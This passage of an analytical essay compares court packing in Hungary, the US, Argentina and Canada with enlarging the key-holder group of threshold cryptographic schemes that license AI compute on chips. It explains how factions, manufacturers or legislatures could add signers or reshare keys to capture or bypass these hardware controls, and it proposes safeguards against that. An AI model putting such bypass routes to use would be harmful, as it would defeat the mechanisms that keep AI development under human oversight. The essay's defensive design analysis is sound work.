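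Kosař's article is mainly about a different court, the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court for ordinary cases. Orbán's government packed it by lowering the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, not by adding seats. The change freed 274 posts across the judiciary, and the government filled many of the vacancies at the Kúria with its own candidates. Most of Kosař's remedies for the Kúria don't involve changing the number of seats either. To replace the court's president, András Varga, he would restore the old six-year term and repeal Varga's special exemption from the retirement age. Judges promoted under Orbán could keep working but would have to compete for their posts again. He also wants random allocation of cases and more open appointments, because he thinks the courts had serious faults even before Orbán.

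A bigger problem is that any power to repair a court can also be used to capture one. *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski 2026) compares the last two Hungarian elections. Orbán's party won 67.8 per cent of the seats with 54 per cent of the vote in 2022, and Tisza won 70 per cent of the seats with the same share of the vote in 2026. A rule that let a party with two thirds of parliament add judges would have given both parties that power. Each could also claim a mandate from the voters, as Orbán did in 2010.

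Hartwich (2026), in *Using Orbán tactics to purge opponents is wrong way to clean up*, prefers the German approach, in which the constitution puts human dignity and the democratic order beyond the reach of any majority. But Hartwich describes a problem with leaving a captured court unchanged. When Hungary's president, Tamás Sulyok, asked the Constitutional Court to intervene, seven judges withdrew over a conflict of interest, and too few remained to decide the case.

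Americans disagree about whether their Supreme Court needs repair. In June 2026 Andy Craig called packing it an "unfortunate necessity" to stop the country's authoritarian drift, and Greenberg (2026) replied the next month in *Against Court-Packing*. The Cato Institute's *Court Packing Is a Dangerous Gambit Best Avoided* points to recent rulings against the president, including one that struck down tariffs he had campaigned on. These rulings are good evidence that the court is unlike Venezuela's tribunal, which never blocked a policy the government cared about.

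A supporter of packing could answer that by the time a court is as obedient as Venezuela's, its opponents may no longer be able to win an election and repair it. Siegel (2022), in *The Trouble with Court-Packing*, takes this worry seriously but still considers packing justifiable only in three "genuinely extreme circumstances". That standard is hard to write into a rule because the people who decide whether circumstances are extreme enough will usually be the ones who want the seats.

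### When each side adds seats

Kosař worries that one round of packing will lead to another, and Greenberg makes this the main argument against starting. If Democrats enlarged the US Supreme Court to thirteen, a later Republican majority could raise it to twenty-five, and Democrats could hardly appeal to a convention they had already broken. Republicans would need only two of those twelve new seats to regain the majority, so how fast the court grows depends partly on whether each side stops at a bare majority.

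In the first version of their simulation, from May 2021, Rozema and colleagues assumed that Congress adds four seats at once and that each later president who packs the court adds just enough for a simple majority. Even with this restraint, the median court grew to 39 members in a century. They also considered justices who time their retirement to help their party. Packing made such timing less worthwhile, presumably because a party that loses a seat can create another, but changes in retirement had little effect on the court's eventual size.

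These results depend on guesses about how politicians will behave. The 2023 version of the study used data on the behaviour of presidents, Congresses and justices to reduce the guesswork. Kastellec's simulation uses a simpler rule in which a party adds two seats each time it takes full control of the government from the other.

A party in the minority may think the risk worth taking because it worries more about losing for four decades than about a court of thirty-nine justices in the next century. Above the Law (2023), reporting on the updated study, says that conservatives would probably control the court until 2065 without a fundamental reform.

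A bigger court is not necessarily worse. Shapiro, who is critical of packing, sees nothing inherently ideological about a larger court. With nineteen seats, each vacancy would matter less and fewer cases would turn on a single vote. He sees the transition as the problem, because somebody has to fill the extra seats.

Somin fears that repeated enlargement would end judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws. If every new government can give itself a friendly majority, the court will do little to restrain any of them. The simulations can't test this because they track how many seats there are and who filled them, not how judges will rule.

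Argentina's history somewhat supports this fear. Between 1947 and 1983, according to Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri, governments changed the Supreme Court's membership for political purposes eight times. Presidents came to believe they were entitled to appoint a majority of the justices. When a journalist questioned Carlos Menem's plan to enlarge the court, Menem asked why he should be the only president in fifty years without "his own Court". Yet the court had only five members when he took office. Earlier presidents had mostly got their way by replacing justices, which a frozen number would not have stopped.

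### Argentina's nine justices

Menem's enlargement is also the best-known counterexample to the claim that packing a court always damages democracy. Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri compare it with court packing in Venezuela under Chávez and Nicolás Maduro. They call packing "policy-driven" if a government wants judges to approve its programme, and "regime-driven" if it wants their help in replacing the political system. Both make courts less independent, but they argue that only the second kind is a step towards ending democracy. They use interviews, memoirs and press reports to classify each case by the government's aims before the packing, so the label doesn't depend on how the judges later rule.

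Menem took office in 1989 during hyperinflation and wanted to privatise much of the economy, but he expected the existing justices to obstruct this. In April 1990 Congress added four seats to the court, and Menem filled those and two vacancies left by resignations. The new seats alone would have given him four justices of nine, one short of a majority, but the vacancies brought his total to six.

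The new court soon ruled for the government. In July 1990 a trial judge halted the sale of the state airline, and the Supreme Court cancelled the order within hours, before any appeal court had ruled. The minister in the case had been Rodolfo Barra's superior and had recommended him for his seat as one of the new justices. In December the court upheld a decree that turned most bank deposits into government bonds payable over ten years. It reasoned partly that Congress had agreed to the decree by not rejecting it.

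In 1997 the court let Menem privatise the country's airports by emergency decree after he had failed to win enough support in Congress. This shows the main drawback of the enlargement, which is that it helped a president get around the elected legislature. A president facing a crisis may have a fair complaint if unelected judges block an economic programme, but that complaint doesn't apply when the opposition comes from elected legislators.

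Democracy nevertheless survived. Argentina's scores on the widely used V-Dem democracy indices stayed roughly level throughout Menem's presidency, and two other measures showed no decline. Voters re-elected him in 1995. When his supporters asked the court to let him run again in 1999, it refused, although the government put heavy pressure on the chief justice, Julio Nazareno, an old friend of the president. One anonymous witness says three justices were willing to side with Menem. Nazareno would not join them because the constitution so plainly ruled out another term, and he even offered to resign.

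Argentina is therefore a counterexample to the claim that enlargement always does harm, but a comparison of two contrasting cases can't show how often enlargement is harmless, or that the government's motive made the difference. A very clear constitutional text may explain the 1999 ruling as much as Menem's aims do. National indices may also miss much of the harm to a single court. Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri acknowledge that researchers still need explicit criteria for telling the two types apart, and that a government can have several motives at once.

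### Canada's eight senators

Canada's constitution avoids the question of motive by limiting the size of the enlargement. Canada has an elected House of Commons and an appointed Senate. Section 26 lets the monarch add four or eight senators on the Governor General's recommendation (Department of Justice Canada, *The Constitution Acts 1867 to 1982*). They must come equally from the four Senate divisions (Ontario, Quebec, the Maritime provinces and the West). Section 27 stops ordinary appointments in each division until its number falls back to twenty-four. The Senate normally has 105 members and can never have more than 113, according to the encyclopedia article *Section 21 of the Constitution Act, 1867*.

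Brian Mulroney was the first prime minister to use the power. In 1990 his Conservative majority in the Commons had passed a bill for a new goods and services tax (GST), but the Liberals controlled the Senate and threatened to defeat it. On 27 September the Queen approved eight new senators, and the Senate passed the bill in December. Foucher (2021), in *Le onzième sénateur*, concludes from evidence in later court cases that the bill would have failed without the new senators.

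The cap meant that Mulroney had to be close to a majority already. The Senate had 104 ordinary seats. If all of them were full and everyone voted with their party, a party needed at least 49 senators for eight more to give it a majority of 57 out of 112. Mulroney had got close through ordinary appointments. The CBC's *When Brian Mulroney upsized the Senate to pass the GST* reports that he had added more than a dozen Conservatives in August and September.

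Canada's eight extra seats were an increase of under 8 per cent. Hungary's Constitutional Court grew by 36 per cent in 2011, Venezuela's tribunal by 60 per cent in 2004, Argentina's court by 80 per cent and South Africa's Senate by 85 per cent. A limit like Canada's would have prevented all four of these enlargements.

On a small body, the effect of a cap depends on the voting rule. Suppose a board of nine may add only one member. Under a simple majority, a party with four seats that gains the new one can force a five-to-five tie, which lets it block decisions but not make them. Under a fixed threshold of six votes, a party with five seats that gains the new one can make decisions alone.

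The pause in appointments makes the enlargement temporary. After a division gains two extra senators, its next two vacancies go unfilled, so the government is in effect making two future appointments early. If it loses power before those vacancies arise, its successor cannot fill them.

But the extra members' decisions can outlast their membership. The GST remained in force, and South Africa's Coloured voters stayed off the common roll after Parliament shrank the Senate again. A constitution that allows temporary members could reasonably bar them from voting on changes to its most protected rules.

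Section 26 also has no test for a real deadlock. *The Constitution of Canada* quotes a British Colonial Secretary who thought the monarch should use the section only if the two houses had a difference "of so serious and permanent a character" that the government could not carry on. Mulroney acted before the Senate had voted on the tax, and the Queen, whose consent was supposed to be the safeguard, agreed. Mulroney had a respectable argument, that an appointed chamber should not overrule an elected one, but he also admitted the tax was unpopular.

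The new senators caused an unexpected problem in New Brunswick, which now had eleven senators but only ten members of the Commons. Another section of the constitution guarantees each province at least as many members as senators. Opponents of the tax argued that the shortfall made the Commons unlawful. Their cases and a related one in British Columbia produced six judgments, though none of the cases reached the Supreme Court. Anyone who makes a number changeable should first check which other rules depend on it.

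### Waiting for the next election

Canada's constitution also shows how to delay an enlargement. According to the Department of Justice Canada's record of the constitution's history, the 1867 text changed the number of seats in the Commons after each census, but the change took effect only once the existing Parliament had ended. The 1946 and 1952 versions kept this delay.

With a delay of this kind, a party voting to add seats to an appointed body would not know who would fill them. Suppose it adds four seats and has an even chance of winning the next election. It is as likely to give its opponents four votes as to gain four itself, so on average it gains nothing. It would have little reason to add seats unless it thought the body needed them.

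Supreme 13 proposes that a party campaign openly for enlargement, win the election and then add the seats. That gives voters a say, but the winner still creates seats that it knows it will fill. Under a delayed rule, the legislature has to commit to the new seats before the election, when it doesn't yet know who will fill them. The rule would also have to stop an outgoing majority from cancelling the seats after losing. Otherwise, the majority could keep the enlargement if it won and repeal it if it lost.

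Delay works less well against a party that expects to keep winning. With an 80 per cent chance of re-election, the party in the example would gain 2.4 votes on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4). Hungary's governing alliance won the 2014 election too, so holding back the Constitutional Court's four new seats until after that election would have delayed the alliance's majority by about a year.

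## How a holder is added to a key scheme

A government has to change a law or a constitution to enlarge a court, and everyone can read the new text. Adding a holder to a compute key scheme may require only a short calculation or an edit to a list stored in a chip. The scheme's design determines who can add a holder and whether the other holders would notice.

Designers can either split a single key into shares or give each holder a complete key and have the chip count signatures.

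### Splitting one key into shares

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Each possible group of five has its own lock, and only the members of that group lack its key.

It is very hard to add a key holder to such a cabinet. A twelfth scientist who is supposed to open it with any five colleagues must have the one key those five lack. Each group of five lacks a different key, so the newcomer needs all 462 and can then open the cabinet alone. To avoid this, the scientists would have to start again with 792 locks.

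Shamir's scheme uses a polynomial instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. The secret key is the curve's height at x = 0, and each holder's share is the curve's height at some other x.

Take a 2-of-3 scheme in which the key is 7. The person who sets it up picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line q(x) = 7 + 3x. The three shares are q(1) = 10, q(2) = 13 and q(3) = 16. When holders 1 and 2 compare shares, they see that the line rises by 3 at each step, so its height at x = 0 must be 10 − 3 = 7. Holder 1 alone knows one point, and for every possible key there is a line through that point. (Real schemes do these sums with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that all possible keys are exactly equally likely to anyone with too few shares.)

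Holders 1 and 2 can now make a fourth share, q(4) = 7 + 12 = 19, and give it to anyone without holder 3's help. Holder 3's share is still 16 and still works, but it now takes three holders to block a signature instead of two, and holder 3 can't tell this from the share.

The two holders can add a newcomer without reconstructing the key. On any straight line, q(4) = 3q(2) − 2q(1), so the newcomer's share here is 39 − 20 = 19. If each holder sent the newcomer their part of this sum, the newcomer could work out both their shares. The two holders therefore first agree on a random number, such as 5. Holder 1 sends −20 + 5 = −15, holder 2 sends 39 − 5 = 34, and the newcomer adds the two to get 19.

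The same method works for any threshold m, so any m holders can create as many new shares as they want. Shamir lists among the scheme's advantages that a company can add shares when executives join without changing anyone else's, as long as the threshold stays the same.

In a compute key scheme, secret sharing fixes the threshold. The degree of the polynomial sets the number of signatures required (m), so the number of holders (n) can grow without changing it. Under a two-thirds rule, the holders would need a new polynomial whenever m went up.

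In a 6-of-9 scheme, any six holders who agree can already sign any licence, but creating new shares can let some of them keep that power after the agreement ends. Suppose that in an emergency three independent holders side once with a faction of three, and the six of them create three shares for the faction's people. The faction then has six shares of its own and can sign any licence without the independents.

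Shamir suggests n = 2k − 1 as a robust choice, for example 5-of-9. The holders can then lose four shares and still recover the key, and a thief who steals four learns nothing about the key. For a given k, 2k − 1 is also the largest n at which two opposing groups can't each sign their own licences.

The number of shares can also grow while the number of people stays the same. In one of Shamir's examples, signing a company's cheques requires three shares. Each executive has one, each vice-president two and the president three, so the president can sign alone. A faction could gain votes by issuing a second share to someone who already has one, so anyone who wants to limit n has to count shares as well as people.

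### The person who deals the shares

In the standard account, which the textbook *Cryptography* follows, a "dealer" constructs the random polynomial and gives each participant a point on it. A dealer who keeps a copy of the polynomial can make more shares at any time without asking anyone, or use the key directly.

A similar problem arises whenever the holders sign something. In Shamir's company, a device reads three executives' magnetic cards, rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key. The executives have to trust the device to destroy it.

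Newer methods avoid both problems. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes threshold signing, in which the holders' devices exchange messages and jointly produce one standard signature. The complete key never exists in one place, even when the holders first create it, so the scheme doesn't need a dealer who knows it.

After a holder is added, the chip still checks one ordinary signature against one public key. It can't distinguish a 6-of-9 scheme from a 6-of-12 scheme, or identify which six holders signed. If six holders add three more, neither the chips nor the licences will show the change.

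### Moving the key to a new group

Holders can replace all the shares while keeping the key, which cryptographers call resharing. To do this, they need a new polynomial with the same height at x = 0. In the example, each holder can add 2x to their share, which changes the line from 7 + 3x to 7 + 5x. They can also choose a polynomial of higher degree, which raises the threshold. The table shows both changes.

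| Holder | Original line, 7 + 3x | New line, 7 + 5x | New curve, 7 + 2x + 2x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| 2 | 13 | 17 | 19 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 | 31 |
| 4 | 19 | 27 | 47 |
| 5 | none | none | 67 |
| Shares needed | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Old shares can't be combined with new ones to recover the key. If holder 1 uses the old share of 10 and holder 2 uses the new share of 17, they get a line with slope 7 and the wrong key, 3. Shamir recommends frequent resharing so that a thief who steals one share this year and another next year can't combine them.

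However, the old shares still work with one another. Suppose the original three holders move to the 3-of-5 scheme in the last column and keep their old numbers. Any two of them can still recover the key from the original line, so the new threshold of three has no effect on them. For it to take effect, at least two of the three must destroy their old shares. In a 6-of-9 scheme, at least four of the nine must do so, and four is the scheme's blocking number. Shamir points out that a share is gone only when its former holder can't access it either, and nobody can prove that they haven't kept a copy.

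Adding holders without changing the threshold takes effect at once, but a group that wants to raise the threshold (m) along with the number of holders (n) has to trust people to destroy their old key shares in private. Creating a new key would be safer, but chips might not accept it. Petrie's 2025 design, for example, builds the public keys permanently into each chip's circuitry, partly to prevent later tampering.

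Resharing can also remove a holder. If everyone except holder 3 moves to the new line and destroys their old shares, holder 3's share, 16, becomes useless. Such a scheme therefore has no built-in equivalent of a judge's security of tenure, and a law or contract would have to provide it.

### Counting signatures

In the second construction, every holder has a complete key pair and the chip stores a list of signers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the procedure in a few lines of code. The procedure is for updates to the chip's rules, but a chip could check licences the same way.

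The chip uses a list that matches each signer's name to a public key, and a threshold, k. When an update arrives, the chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the file. It then goes through the attached signatures one by one, skipping any whose signer isn't on the list or is already in its tally. It checks each of the others against the fingerprint using the signer's public key, and adds the signer's name to the tally if the signature is valid. It accepts the update as soon as the tally reaches k, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

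The threshold is fixed here too, because the chip's calculation doesn't use the length of the list. With k = 6, a chip works the same way whether its list has nine names or twelve. A programmer could easily make the threshold proportional, for instance by having the chip calculate k as two thirds of the number of names on the list, but would have to decide to do that.

The code also counts names rather than keys, so if somebody listed the same public key under two names, its owner could sign twice. A real system could easily rule this out, but it couldn't stop one government from creating two different keys and finding a friendly agency to hold the second. *Resourced Authority*, in which voters decide how much compute an AI agent gets, handles a similar problem by assuming an outside system has already verified that the voters are all different people.

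The most important provision for enlargement is that an update can change who may approve later updates and how many approvals they need. Under a 6-of-9 rule, six holders can install a list of twelve. They could also keep the same nine holders and lower the threshold to three, which would let a faction of three act alone. But it is hard to give an innocent reason for lowering the threshold, whereas there are respectable reasons for adding holders.

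*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives two reasons for adding approvers. A larger and more varied group generally protects better against abuse, and smaller states may not want to join an agreement in which they have no say. The paper suggests letting a bloc of smaller states act together as one approver, which gives them a voice while adding only one approver to the total.

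Holders will also need to change the list for routine reasons, such as replacing a lost key or moving to signatures that quantum computers can't forge. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) notes that when a system counts ordinary signatures, its members can switch to new keys one at a time. But an update that replaces three old keys and adds three new ones could look like maintenance. Petrie's hardwired keys would prevent that, but they would also make it impossible to replace a stolen key in chips already in use.

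A signer list leaves better evidence than secret sharing, because the signatures on an update show anyone who sees it exactly who approved it. But six holders could sign an update privately and load it only onto chips in their own data centres. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a similar risk, in which a few approvers secretly extend the old rules for some of their chips. One of its remedies is to have chips report remotely which version they are running, but an owner could claim that those chips had been lost in transit.

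Opponents of an enlargement can't undo it by reinstalling the earlier list. The designs include rollback protection, which stops a chip from returning to an older version, because an attacker could otherwise restore one with known flaws. To shorten the list again, opponents would need enough signatures from holders on the enlarged list.

### A server in the middle

Designers could also combine a signer list with a single key. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) describes how some cryptocurrency custodians do this. A secure device checks each approver's signature and, once it has enough, signs the transaction with a master key. A licensing office could work the same way, with chips that recognise only the master key.

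This would be simple to run, and the office could add a holder without touching any chips. But anyone who gains control of the device can ignore the approvers. The paper calls the device and its key a single point whose compromise "bypasses the quorum entirely".

As a remedy, the paper proposes that approvers would have to combine secret shares to produce what it calls a seal, in addition to collecting signatures. An administrator who added three names to the device's list would still lack three shares of the seal, and so could not enlarge the group alone. Any m holders who agreed could still enlarge it by editing the list and issuing the shares.

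### Who can raise n

The existing holders are the most obvious candidates to add new ones. In both constructions, m of them can do so, the same number needed for an ordinary decision, unless the designers provide otherwise. A faction with c votes therefore needs the help of m − c other holders, but it may need their help only once.

Enlargement can also take away the veto of a holder with several votes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that major states will insist on enough votes to block new rules alone. But if three smaller states join a 6-of-9 scheme with one vote each and the threshold stays at six, a major state needs seven votes to block a rule alone, up from four.

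In a scheme with a dealer, the dealer is the second party who might be able to add holders. A dealer who has kept the polynomial can do so in secret, and so can anyone who steals it.

The third is the company that makes the chips. In the flexible-guarantee designs, the approvers' public keys go into each device during assembly. Suppose nine holders control the current generation of chips, and the manufacturer lists twelve for the next. Existing chips don't change, so the nine never get to vote on the new list. They keep all their power over the old chips, but those chips lose their importance. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor is launched.

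A longer list might not even look odd. Petrie recommends different keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who steals one key can't unlock them all. That is good security practice, but owners would also get used to seeing different keys on different chips.

Inspections would help against a manufacturer that acted in secret. The flexible-guarantee proposal would put representatives of an international body in the factories and have inspectors thoroughly test about one finished device in a thousand. If 1,000 devices had the wrong list, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one, and with 10,000 it would almost certainly include one. But inspectors compare devices with the agreed design, so if the agreement doesn't fix the number of holders, the manufacturer can change the design openly and pass every test.

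In some designs, the manufacturer can also change chips that it has already sold. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposed adding licences to existing chips through their firmware, the basic software that starts a chip. The firmware would contain the regulator's public key, and the chip would accept any sufficiently recent firmware that the manufacturer had signed. Petrie suggests that each licence could require signatures from several regulators, or perhaps two thirds of them, in case one lost its key. But the manufacturer could replace the whole list of regulators' keys by signing new firmware, so even a scheme that required six of nine regulators to sign would depend on the manufacturer's signature alone. Petrie acknowledges part of this danger, warning that a disloyal employee or a thief with the manufacturer's key could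 produce firmware that looked legitimate.

The last candidate is a legislature, which can give orders to any of the others. Petrie's 2024 paper considers a regulation that would require owners to update the firmware on chips they have already bought. A legislature could also dictate by law which names a manufacturer puts on the list.

A legislature could probably enlarge the scheme most easily through the manufacturer. To do it through the holders, it would need authority over six of the nine, which it won't have if they are spread across nine countries. But there are very few manufacturers. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a supply chain that depends on Nvidia for chip design and TSMC for fabrication. An ordinary majority in the country where the chip designer has its headquarters could therefore enlarge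 an internationally balanced group of holders. Turkey's government did something similar in 2011, when it enlarged the two highest courts by ordinary statute.

Foreign owners could refuse to install the new firmware, at least for a while. But under the flexible-guarantee design, each licence can specify the oldest firmware version it will work with. If the people who issue licences accept the change, a chip without the new list stops working when its current licence runs out.

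### How working systems add a holder

Engineers who run shared-key systems for other purposes have already had to decide who may change the list of keys. The Update Framework, a design that protects software updates from tampering, uses a root file that contains the trusted keys and the number of signatures required, according to its *Roles and metadata*. A new root file must meet the signature requirements of both the old list and the new one. If the old list requires two signatures and the new one three, the file needs at least two from keys on the old list and three from keys on the new list. The code for Fuchsia, an operating system developed by Google, includes the same check.

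Requiring a quorum of the new list as well as the old one adds little protection against packing. Suppose the keepers go from 6-of-9 to 6-of-12. The six old holders who sign the change are on both lists, so their signatures satisfy both tests and the newcomers don't have to sign. If the new threshold were eight, the six would need two more signatures, which the newcomers would provide. The second test is still useful because it shows that enough people on the new list have working keys. Without it, a mistake in the list could lock everyone out.

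The old quorum protects the incumbents only once, because even a computer that has been offline for years downloads every version of the root file in order and checks each one against the version immediately before it. Once a faction has its six votes, its own signatures are enough to approve the next enlargement. Venezuela's tribunal was in much the same position when its new justices helped decide whether their own seats were lawful.

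The Update Framework also uses root keys, which the specification says should be stored offline, to approve changes to the signer lists, and separate keys to approve everyday files. The people who sign everyday files therefore can't add signers to their own group. This may be the more useful feature for compute keys. A compute scheme could likewise give one group the power to sign licences and another the power to change the signer list.

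In shared cryptocurrency wallets, the same group usually approves both spending and changes to its own membership. Safe, a program for such wallets, stores the list of owners and the threshold on a blockchain, a public ledger. The owners need as many approvals to add or remove someone as they need to spend money. Safe's *Smart Account Reference* describes a command that adds an owner and sets the threshold in one step, so whoever proposes a tenth owner for a 6-of-9 wallet also has to propose a threshold for the enlarged group. The new threshold can be any number from one to ten. The sample code in the documentation sets it to one, which would let any owner empty the wallet alone.

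Each addition leaves a public record, so an outvoted owner can see what happened. But the threshold doesn't apply to "modules", extra programs that owners can enable to carry out transactions without any owner's signature. A badly written or hostile module could presumably add owners too. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* limits its claims about this kind of wallet to cases where no module or administrator can bypass the quorum.

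The internet's root key is the starting point for checking that answers from the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numbers, are genuine. An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps the key in secure devices. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* (2025) requires three of seven "Crypto Officers" to take part before anyone can activate a device that holds the key. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.

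IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* explains that each of these officers brings a physical key that opens a safe deposit box containing credentials for the signing equipment. They also watch the ceremony and report to the public on how it went. They don't hold shares of the root key. With a threshold of three, two separate groups of officers could each supply enough credentials. That would be alarming in a compute scheme, but it matters much less here because the officers can do nothing without the operator's equipment and staff.

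The numbers three and seven are in the operator's own written policy. According to IANA's *KSK Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure v3.8* (2025), the operator's internal Policy Management Authority approves its disaster recovery procedures. It presumably approves the key policy too. Changing the number of officers doesn't appear to technically require the officers' consent. An operator that wanted to misuse the key would gain little by quietly packing the group of officers, since they are public witnesses and outsiders would probably ask about new ones. That safeguard depends on people paying attention, much as the convention of nine justices does in the United States.

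The US government considered a more distributed arrangement in 2008, before the root key existed. One published option, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have split the key among several separate operators (six in its diagram). Under that plan, a quorum of the operators could have added a holder by issuing another share, but no single operator could have changed the number of holders by rewriting its own policy.

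## Whether the number of key holders needs the same protection

The case for protecting n, the number of key holders, as firmly as the holders themselves has three steps:

1. A compute key scheme protects its holders from removal so that no faction can reach m signatures by itself.
2. A faction can also reach m signatures by adding holders who are loyal to it.
3. A faction can therefore bypass a rule that protects the holders but not their number.

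The third step follows from the other two, but neither of those is always true.

Protection from removal also lets people disagree safely. Outvoted judges on Hungary's Constitutional Court could still publish dissents, so their tenure was useful even when they lost. Key holders benefit much less, because a chip only counts signatures, and one holder's refusal has no effect unless it leaves fewer than the required m. The first step therefore describes key schemes better than courts.

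The second step depends on how the founders wrote the threshold.

### What a new seat is worth

Suppose a faction can either replace an opponent with a loyal holder or add a loyal holder. The faction can act alone with m votes and has a veto with n − m + 1. Replacing an opponent brings it one vote closer to both acting alone and having a veto. If the threshold m rises by r with each new seat, adding a loyal holder brings the faction 1 − r votes closer to acting alone and r votes closer to a veto.

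| Change | Votes closer to acting alone | Votes closer to a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an opponent, any threshold | 1 | 1 |
| Add a holder, fixed threshold (r = 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Add a holder, two-thirds threshold (r = ⅔ on average) | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| Add a holder, everyone must sign (r = 1) | 0 | 1 |

The last two columns sum to one whenever the faction adds a holder. The threshold rule therefore determines whether the new holder helps the faction to act or to obstruct, but it can't make the addition harmless.

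If the threshold is fixed, adding a holder brings a faction closer to control by exactly as much as replacing one, so the number of holders needs the same protection as the holders themselves. Key schemes that split one key and those that count signatures both have a fixed threshold unless their designers choose otherwise. If the threshold is instead two-thirds of the holders, a faction has to add three holders to gain as much as it would by replacing one. Weaker protection might then be enough to prevent a takeover, but not obstruction.

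Protecting the number of key holders more firmly than the holders themselves gains little, because a faction will use whichever route is easier. If six of nine holders can remove a signer, a strict limit on the number of signers won't stop them from replacing the other three.

Some voting rules give newcomers even more power. In *Resourced Authority*, people contribute a special currency for or against letting an AI agent run. The model adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, so many small contributions count for more than one large one. Five supporters who give 4 each score 100, while one objector who gives 36 scores only 36. But two more objectors who give 4 each would raise the score against the agent to 100 and tie the vote. *Resourced Authority* calls custody of the licence-signing key "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail",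 and the same description applies to control of the membership list.

### An outsider, and a quorum that lasts a day

Enlargement can look pointless if adding a key holder takes m signatures, because a faction with fewer than m can't add anyone and a faction with m can already sign any licence it likes.

But a manufacturer, or a legislature that gives it orders, may be able to add holders without any signatures from existing holders. Raising the requirement for new members from six signatures to eight would not prevent this. The protection has to come from the agreement that inspectors check the chips against, which should state n and m as numbers.

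The other possibility is that a coalition has m signatures for one day and uses them to stay in control. Suppose six holders of a 6-of-9 scheme add six loyal signers, making fifteen, and leave the threshold at six. If one member chose all the newcomers, that member no longer needs the other five, because the newcomers can supply all six signatures. If each member chose one newcomer, any three members can now act with their newcomers, and so can the other three. The three holders outside the coalition used to need one ally to block a licence. Blocking now takes ten of the fifteen signers, so they need seven allies.

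The coalition's members are therefore taking a risk too, and careful ones would refuse. But a faction can keep asking. Suppose it controls three holders, and each of the other six has a one in ten chance of agreeing to any given request, perhaps because of haste, pressure or a misleading explanation. The chance that at least three of them agree to the same request is about 1.6 per cent. If the faction asks every week for a year, it has a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

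A faction that obtains one ordinary licence gains a limited amount of computing, but if it succeeds even once in changing the membership list, it can gain permanent control. If adding members required eight signatures, the faction's chance of success over the year would fall to 0.3 per cent. If it required six signatures and then six again some months later, the chance would be about 1.3 per cent. These figures treat the six holders as independent. A real emergency could sway several of them together, so the true chances are probably higher.

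Even if the number of key holders is fixed, a temporary majority could still make decisions that outlast it. *Part III* of the series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a scheme in which each update to a chip's rules sets its own lifetime. If six of nine holders could pass updates, they could approve rules in one afternoon that last ten years. The scheme therefore also needs a maximum lifetime that the holders can't change through the ordinary update process. Petrie's off-switch design is safer in this respect because its one-time random numbers prevent anyone from signing next year's licences today. However, a coalition could still grant an enormous allowance if nothing limits its size.

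### Why large states would want a veto

Aarne and Petrie's basic design avoids most of this by requiring every approver to sign any change to the rules. A rule is then likely to reflect agreement about a danger rather than one group's political goals.

When every approver must sign, a new restriction needs the consent of the one least worried about the risk, so that approver in effect decides how cautious the whole system is. A larger group is more likely to include someone who isn't worried at all. It also takes longer to agree, which is a problem if AI is developing quickly. If each approver independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a sensible new rule, three approvers will all accept it 73 per cent of the time, nine will 39 per cent of the time and fifteen will 21 per cent of the time. If only six of the nine had to agree, the rule would pass 99 per cent of the time.

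The alternative is a rule that requires only k of n votes. States could have different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think even a large multinational company might have enough bargaining power to get one. But they expect major states to resist any arrangement in which others can outvote them. A majority could pass a rule that slows a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, because of a political quarrel or to force that country to share its technology.

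They write that a state needs n − k votes to block new rules on its own, but it needs n − k + 1. Under a 6-of-9 rule, n − k is three. If a state has three votes, the other members have six, which is enough to pass any rule. The state needs four votes to block them.

Aarne and Petrie also give reasons for a state to accept a vote without a veto. A majority that can overrule any single state is a check on the concentration of power, and states might agree to it if none of them knew which one would end up alone. It would help if chips had a permanent "baseline ruleset" that applied when their current rules expired. Somewhat like a bill of rights, it would always allow small-scale computing, which an outvoted state could fall back on. But that state would lose the ability to do frontier AI research, which a major power would probably find unacceptable, and a baseline would be hard to include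 in early versions of the technology.

An approver could also abuse its veto. If rules expire and every approver must sign the new ones, an approver that has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's. Letting a majority extend the existing rules is meant to prevent this, but enlargement could give one approver that majority. If one of three approvers had two allies added as approvers, it would control three of five votes. It could then extend the existing rules indefinitely and veto every replacement.

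Losing a veto may also give a state a reason to leave. Aarne and Petrie model an agreement between two blocs and set the value of staying in it at 1. In their main example, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, losing it is worth nothing, and the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe for both. A bloc expects to gain by leaving first only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74 per cent. If an enlargement took away one bloc's veto and lowered its value of staying to 0.8, that break-even chance would fall to 59 per cent. The 0.8 is invented, but a state that joined because it had a veto clearly has less reason to stay without one.

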